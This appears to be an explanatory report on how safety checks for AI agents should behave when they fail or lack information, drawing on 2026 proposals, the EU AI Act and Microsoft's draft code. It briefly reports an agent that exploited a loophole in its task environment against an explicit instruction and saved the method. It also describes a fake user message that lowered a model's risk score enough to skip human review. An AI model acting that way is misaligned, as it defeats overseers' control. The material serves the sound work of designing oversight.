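If the software fails closed, nearly one task in five would stop for no good reason, and the operator might well switch to failing open. Retrying once is a better solution. If the failures are independent, the chance that both attempts fail is one in a million per call, or about 0.02% per task. Retries do not help if the judging model is down for an hour, since every attempt then fails for the same reason.

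For a long outage, the choice should depend on the action. If an agent is running tests in a disposable copy of a project, a mistake may do about as much harm as the delay. Under the earlier rule for weighing these harms, blocking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a hazard exceeds 50%. If the agent wants to delete the only copy of a customer database, and losing it would be 100,000 times as harmful as the delay, the threshold is about 0.001%. Reading a file usually risks little harm, unless the file holds passwords and the agent can also send messages to the internet.

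A single setting for all actions does not account for the differences between them. Cisco's setup guide *Gemini CLI* describes an add-on that checks the agent's actions. The add-on's `fail_mode` setting can be "open" or "closed", and the sample configuration uses "open". An operator who chooses "open" so that tests can continue during an outage would also let a deletion through.

Failing open is easier to defend if someone can see how often it happens. To the user, a broken checker that approves everything looks the same as a working one that has found nothing wrong, so an outage could last for weeks if nobody is tracking it. The program should therefore record every call it allowed without an answer and warn the operator when the number rises.

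An agent program can also fail closed without abandoning the task. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested rule-based checks that explain why they rejected a call, such as a missing customer number, so the agent can correct it and try again. After a set number of attempts, the program blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history. The checks rescued 19.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. But they looked for faulty or unnecessary calls, and an explanation cannot help an agent whose checker is offline. The alert matters more in that case, and some researchers propose making an agent's permission depend on whether a reviewer is available.

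### Stopping an agent that is already running

A user who has approved an agent's tools in advance can still interrupt the agent, but interrupting it also depends on software. Gemini CLI 0.64.0 fixed the handling of Ctrl+C, the usual key combination for stopping a program, so that an emergency stop would reach the code that cancels work in progress. According to Releasebot, an earlier release fixed another component in which cancelling a task did not reliably end the agent's loop.

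Even a stop command that works perfectly comes only after the user has noticed a problem. If an agent acts every two seconds and the user needs ten seconds to understand the problem and press the keys, the agent will have taken five more actions. Stopping it also does not restore a deleted file or recall an email. Blocking actions like these before they run protects the user far better than a stop button, so a check that fails open is most dangerous for these actions.

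## Proposed rules that tie an AI agent's permission to complete evidence and available reviewers

Many agent programs let an action go ahead when a safety check returns no result. Several proposals from 2026 would reverse that default, allowing an agent to act only while every required check has passed and the facts behind any approval are still current. If an action required human review, a qualified reviewer would also have to be available. Researchers have tested these proposals only on constructed cases and in simulations, so their benefits and drawbacks in real use are still unknown.

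### The Runtime Assurance Contract

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a "Runtime Assurance Contract", a policy that determines what an agent may do next from what the system currently knows. It has six parts:

| Part | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Autonomy boundary | Whether an action is allowed, needs review or is forbidden |
| Component eligibility | Whether a particular model or tool may do this task under present conditions |
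| Transition policy | The next step, such as retrying, asking a person, waiting, acting or stopping |
| Human authority and capacity | Who may review, how soon they must answer and how many requests they can handle |
| Evidence record | What the system writes down at every step |
| Hard gates | The checks that must all pass before the agent acts |

The permission formula combines the transition policy with the gates:

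Permit = [next step is "act"] ∧ [g₁ = 1] ∧ [g₂ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ = 1]

The symbol ∧ means "and", and g₁ to gₙ are the gates that apply to the action. Each gate returns 1 for pass, 0 for fail or ⊥ for unknown. A single 0 or ⊥ blocks the action. The system may leave out a gate only if the policy records why that gate does not apply, which makes it harder to skip a check by accident.

Zabolotnii lists six gates as a minimum. The action must be within the agent's boundary, its information must be fresh and traceable, and the record of events must be complete. The component must be eligible, any required reviewer must be able to answer in time, and all earlier failures must be resolved.

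The response to a block depends on which gate caused it. For example, an ineligible model leads to a switch or a stop, while an unresolved failure may lead to a retry. Each retry uses part of a fixed budget, and once that runs out, the system can only ask a person, wait or stop.

### The medication order

Zabolotnii illustrates the contract with an agent preparing a medication order. The patient's medication list is out of date, so the gate for fresh information fails and the agent has to fetch the list again. The new list passes, but the policy also requires a clinician to review the order, so the system sends it to a qualified clinician if one can answer within the deadline. An ordinary permission check might have allowed every step, because the agent was entitled to use each tool.

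If no clinician can answer in time, the system must defer the order or stop. It may never treat the missing review as approval.

The reviewer gate checks workload as well as qualifications. If 12 orders are waiting, two clinicians are on duty and each review takes five minutes, a new order will wait about 30 minutes. If the deadline is 20 minutes, the gate can fail immediately, and the hospital can look for another solution instead of adding to the queue. Waymo's cars added to a similar queue during the San Francisco power cut.

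A clinician's approval covers only the versions of the order, medication list and rules that the clinician reviewed. The approval lapses if a colleague adds a drug to the list before the agent submits the order, but it stands if the clinician goes home and nothing else changes. In either case, the system runs all the gates again just before the order goes out.

Deferring an order is safe only if the patient can wait. Zabolotnii acknowledges that failing closed can delay care, and the contract has to name someone responsible for the safe fallback. That may be enough for a routine prescription, but for an urgent drug the hospital also needs to decide in advance what that person will do, such as having a doctor place the order by hand.

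### Why a low total can hide a serious risk

Some systems use a weighted score instead of gates. They multiply each risk signal m by a weight w, add the results, and refuse the action if the total reaches a threshold τ:

refuse if w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ ≥ τ

Zabolotnii takes an example from a software vendor's documentation, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's login details scores only 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38, so the system does not quarantine it. Even certainty would not be enough. If each signal is either 0 or 1, there are seven combinations in which something is wrong:

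| Signals present (by weight) | Total | Score rule | All-gates rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Allows | Refuses |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | Allows | Refuses |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | Allows | Refuses |
| 0.30 and 0.25 | 0.55 | Allows | Refuses |
| 0.45 and 0.25 | 0.70 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0.45 and 0.30 | 0.75 | Refuses | Refuses |
| All three | 1.00 | Refuses | Refuses |

Zabolotnii proves that the two rules agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight. This result holds when every signal is 0 or 1, both rules read the same signals, the weights and the threshold are positive, and each signal appears alone in at least one case.

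To prove the "if" part, suppose the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight. When no signal is present, the total is 0, which is below the threshold, so both rules allow the action. When at least one signal is present, the total is at least that signal's weight, so it reaches the threshold and both rules refuse the action.

To prove the "only if" part, suppose the threshold is greater than some weight w. If the signal with that weight appears alone, the total is w, which is below the threshold. The score rule then disagrees with the gates, because it allows an action that they block.

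To make the score in the vendor's example as strict as gates, the threshold would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.25 or lower. Any one signal would then trigger a refusal, so the weights would make no difference. A developer who wants that strictness might as well use gates, which also record which check failed.

The proof does not cover missing signals. If a program enters a missing signal as 0, the missing information counts as clean, and the action can be allowed even with a threshold of 0.25. Entering it as 1 would cause the action to be refused, as happens at the gates when a result is unknown.

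The advantage of scores is that a single false alarm need not stop the work. If ten independent gates each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless actions, together they refuse about 9.6%. Zabolotnii would still use scores to monitor agents and to decide which actions deserve a closer look, but not to waive a gate.

This limit matters more for language models because text can influence their scores. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment that paused any action a model scored at 3 or more out of 10 for risk. When testers added a fake message from the user, the average score for a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3, so the action would have gone ahead without a person seeing it. Under the contract, a model's judgement counts as evidence but can never grant permission.

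### What the tests found

Zabolotnii tested the rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. Half were harmless, and the other 87 contained a fault, such as a password hidden in encoded text or a change that stopped the project's tests from running. The correct response was to block 63 of the faulty writes and send 24 to a human for review.

| Rule | Let through, of 63 to block | Let through, of 24 to review | Harmless cases refused, of 87 |
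|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, first run | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Gates, after changes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Vendor's example score | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Tuned score, after changes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Permission check on the declared action only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The zeros for the gates are weak evidence, because Zabolotnii wrote the cases and then changed the gates after seeing which cases the gates missed. The tuned score matched the gates on every case, as expected from the proof. Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weights and threshold, and 30 matched, all with thresholds of 0.25 or less.

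A second set of 124 cases gave a better test of the gates. OpenAI's Codex wrote them from a description of the policy, without seeing the gates or any earlier results. The gates let through 35 of the 79 faults and refused one of the 45 harmless cases. The tuned score let through the same 35, and the vendor's example let through 78.

Zabolotnii then examined each of the 35. Two got through because of a mistake in the test setup. Eleven were placeholder passwords that the gates ignore on purpose, and six weakened a test in a way that a separate check was supposed to catch. Excluding the placeholders and the weakened tests, the gates missed 16 of 62 faults, or about 26%.

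Another experiment tested how much the contract's decisions improve when it includes a record of earlier steps. Zabolotnii wrote 18 sequences of events, each with a correct final decision. A version that used only the current gates got 12 right. One that kept old checks and approvals after the facts had changed got 13, and one that treated a reviewer as always available got 16. The full contract got all 18, which was expected because Zabolotnii wrote both the contract and the correct answers.

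The last test involved 72 attempts to merge changes into a protected copy of a program's code. Two AI judges, working separately from the written policy, agreed on whether to allow, review or block each attempt. The contract matched all their decisions, as did a separately written program that followed the same policy and stored the same information. Zabolotnii calls this program a full stateful baseline.

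The contract therefore showed no advantage over another careful implementation of the same rules. Its value is its list of decisions a designer has to make, which developers could build into software they already use. No action in the merge test had to wait because a reviewer was unavailable, so the evidence for that rule comes from only two of the 18 hand-written sequences.

### Faults that no check looks for

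Failing closed could not have prevented the 16 misses. Seven of them were passwords or other login details in unusual places, such as inside a database address or split across several lines. The scanner read the file, finished normally and returned "pass", so the system had no failed or unknown result to act on, however it combined the results.

A rule that lists what is permitted has an advantage here over a detector that looks for known faults. Only one of the 16 misses occurred at the boundary on where the agent could write, which starts from a list of permitted locations. The other 15 occurred in detectors for login details or test tampering. But nobody can list every acceptable line of code, so a coding agent will always need some detectors of known faults.

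Repeating a check helps only if the result might be different the next time. A scanner that doesn't recognise a split password, for example, will miss it every time. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports robot simulations in which a monitor detected 61.3% of violations while the robots were working. If a monitor has a 60% chance of detecting a continuing violation at each check, and the checks are independent, it will detect about 94% of such violations within three checks.

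A missing condition in the rules causes the same problem. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate for robots controlled by language models, which compares each action with a mission signed by an authorised person. In an early test, the mission was supposed to let a robot return to its base only when a trusted sensor showed a low battery. The person setting up the mission had left out that condition, so the gate correctly applied the incomplete rule and let the robot return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

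### Approvals that expire when the facts change

A correct approval can also become wrong before an agent acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which needs senior approval.

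Bhadane and colleagues distinguish an approval, which is a recorded decision, from an "allowance", which is current permission to carry it out. The system records every fact and rule the decision relied on, including the amount. When the new estimate arrives, the allowance lapses and the system holds the payment for a senior reviewer. If the estimate later returns to $4,800, the old allowance does not come back, and the system has to make a new decision.

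Comparing the amount with the $5,000 limit just before payment would also have caught this error. The separate allowance is more useful when a change crosses no numerical limit. In another of their examples, a senior underwriter approves insurance for a property after reviewing three exceptions to the company's guidelines. An inspector then reports a fourth. The approval is still on file and the agent is still entitled to issue the policy, but nobody with the necessary authority has considered the fourth exception.

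To test the design, Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, 27 with failures and 15 without. In 15 of the failure cases, a change made an earlier approval invalid. A comparison system that never rechecked its approvals missed all 15. The new design identified them all and held 14 of the actions in time. In the remaining case, the system had already acted while the approval was valid, so it could only compensate for the result.

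This protection required more human work. The new design sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with five for the other system. Nine extra reviews for 14 fewer harmful results is an excellent ratio, but it would probably be worse in ordinary work, which has far fewer failures than the test cases. If only one change in 100 mattered, reviewers might have to look at many harmless changes for each harmful one. The comparison also favored the new design because many existing systems, unlike the other system tested, recheck their rules just before acting.

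Designers have to choose which changes cancel an allowance. Bhadane and colleagues tried a version in which any change to the file cancelled it. In five extra cases full of irrelevant events, this version made 74 new decisions and cancelled five allowances needlessly. The version that considered only relevant facts did neither. But if the designer forgets to list a relevant fact, the old allowance stays in force when that fact changes. For an irreversible action, such as a large payment, it is better to include facts that might be relevant and accept some needless reviews.

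The design can also fail open when it does not receive word of a change. If the $7,200 estimate is unread in an adjuster's inbox, the payment system has no record of it and treats the $4,800 figure as current. Bhadane and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on every relevant event reaching the log in time. A heartbeat from the software that sends estimates could reveal a broken connection, but it would not detect an unread email.

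### Rebuilding permission before every action

*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) goes further by letting no permission carry over from one action to the next. Under "reconstructive authority", the system uses current information to determine whether the agent may act before each action. It executes the action if it has all the information it needs and the rules permit the action, denies it if the rules forbid it, and halts if it cannot determine whether the rules permit it.

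Fernandez's example is a money transfer that depends on the state of the recipient's account, a transaction limit and a risk indicator. Each has an uncertainty between 0 and 1, and the system accepts uncertainties up to 0.2. If the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.1 and all other conditions are met, the transfer goes ahead. If the system has all the information it needs and the amount is above the limit, it denies the transfer. If the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.35, it halts, looks for better information and tries again.

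Fernandez's rule separates "fail" from "unknown", but because of the order of its checks, it returns "halt" when the amount is above the limit and the risk indicator is missing. The system then searches for a risk reading that cannot change the answer. Returning "deny" as soon as any required condition fails would avoid this search.

Fernandez proves that the system will eventually leave the halted state if the missing information becomes available for long enough. If it never does, the system may stay halted indefinitely. The proposal lets the system ask for help, but the loop in Fernandez's code only waits and retries. Zabolotnii's retry budget is a useful addition because it forces a decision to escalate, defer or stop.

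Fernandez writes that, for safety-critical systems, "halting is always preferable to acting without constructible authority". The rule suits a bank transfer, which can usually wait, but it is too strong for a machine without a safe state, such as an insulin pump or an airliner in flight, which must be allowed to take some actions on incomplete information.

### Actions a robot may take without new approval

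AuthGuard-R's gate fails closed for ordinary work, rejecting any action if the mission has expired, the robot's information is stale or the checking software produces an error. A separate policy may let the robot stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or call for help. People approve these emergency actions in advance, and Chepuri and Srivastava would attach narrow conditions to each.

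The set should be small because an agent could otherwise claim an emergency to escape its normal limits. The conditions also need care because they may depend on the information that has just gone missing. A robot that cannot determine its position cannot safely return to a marked spot. Releasing its grip might free someone's trapped hand or drop a heavy load on them. Stopping and calling for help need the least information, so they are sensible first choices for a slow robot on a level floor.

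The emergency policy must keep working when the main gate fails. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a gate crash should never cause a robot's controller to carry out the language model's raw command. Engineers could store the emergency actions in the low-level controller so that it can stop the robot without a message from the gate. Calls for help should use a separate connection for the same reason.

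Software agents could have a similar set. A coding agent that loses its checker might be allowed to save its work in a separate place, write down what it was doing and alert a person. Deleting temporary files would be a poor choice for the set, since the agent might be wrong about which files are temporary.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The Act also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

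Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers may achieve partly through backup or fail-safe plans. The article doesn't specify whether a system with a missing input should continue, use a fallback or stop. The American rules for insulin dosing don't specify this either.

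Neither article applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

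The amendment moved machinery, including many robots, out of the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write the same requirements into the EU's machinery rules. An ordinary coding agent may not be high-risk, in which case Article 14 would not require its maker to provide a stop button.

Article 14 gives people the power to intervene, but for most systems it does not settle what happens if nobody does. The exception is systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. An organisation may not act on a match from one of these systems unless at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement in areas such as policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

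The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not set a maximum queue length or response time. A company could employ well-trained reviewers with full authority and still have too few on a busy day. Zabolotnii's gate for reviewers would be a practical way to meet the law's purpose, because it compares the number of requests with what the reviewers can handle.

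### Microsoft's draft code

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models and asked for comments over six weeks. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Any breach counts as a failure, so a model must leave a task unfinished if finishing it would require breaking a rule.

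Counting every breach as a failure follows the same logic as Zabolotnii's gates. If a model were trained with a score that gave 10 points for finishing a task and deducted 3 for breaking a rule, it would earn 7 points by breaking the rule and finishing, but none by obeying and failing. If any breach reduces the score to zero, finishing the task can no longer make up for it. But this works only for breaches that somebody detects, since a model whose breach went unnoticed would still earn all 10 points.

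Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the company would use the code to train its models after the consultation. Training can make a model less likely to attempt a forbidden action, but it does not block an attempt. Zabolotnii describes an agent that found a way around the rules of its task environment, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved the method for later. A model trained on Microsoft's code would still need gates outside the model that the agent cannot change.

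An AI agent's promise to accept shutdown has no effect until somebody orders it to shut down. The company running the agent therefore has to decide how long the agent may work without a person available, and which actions must wait until somebody is available.
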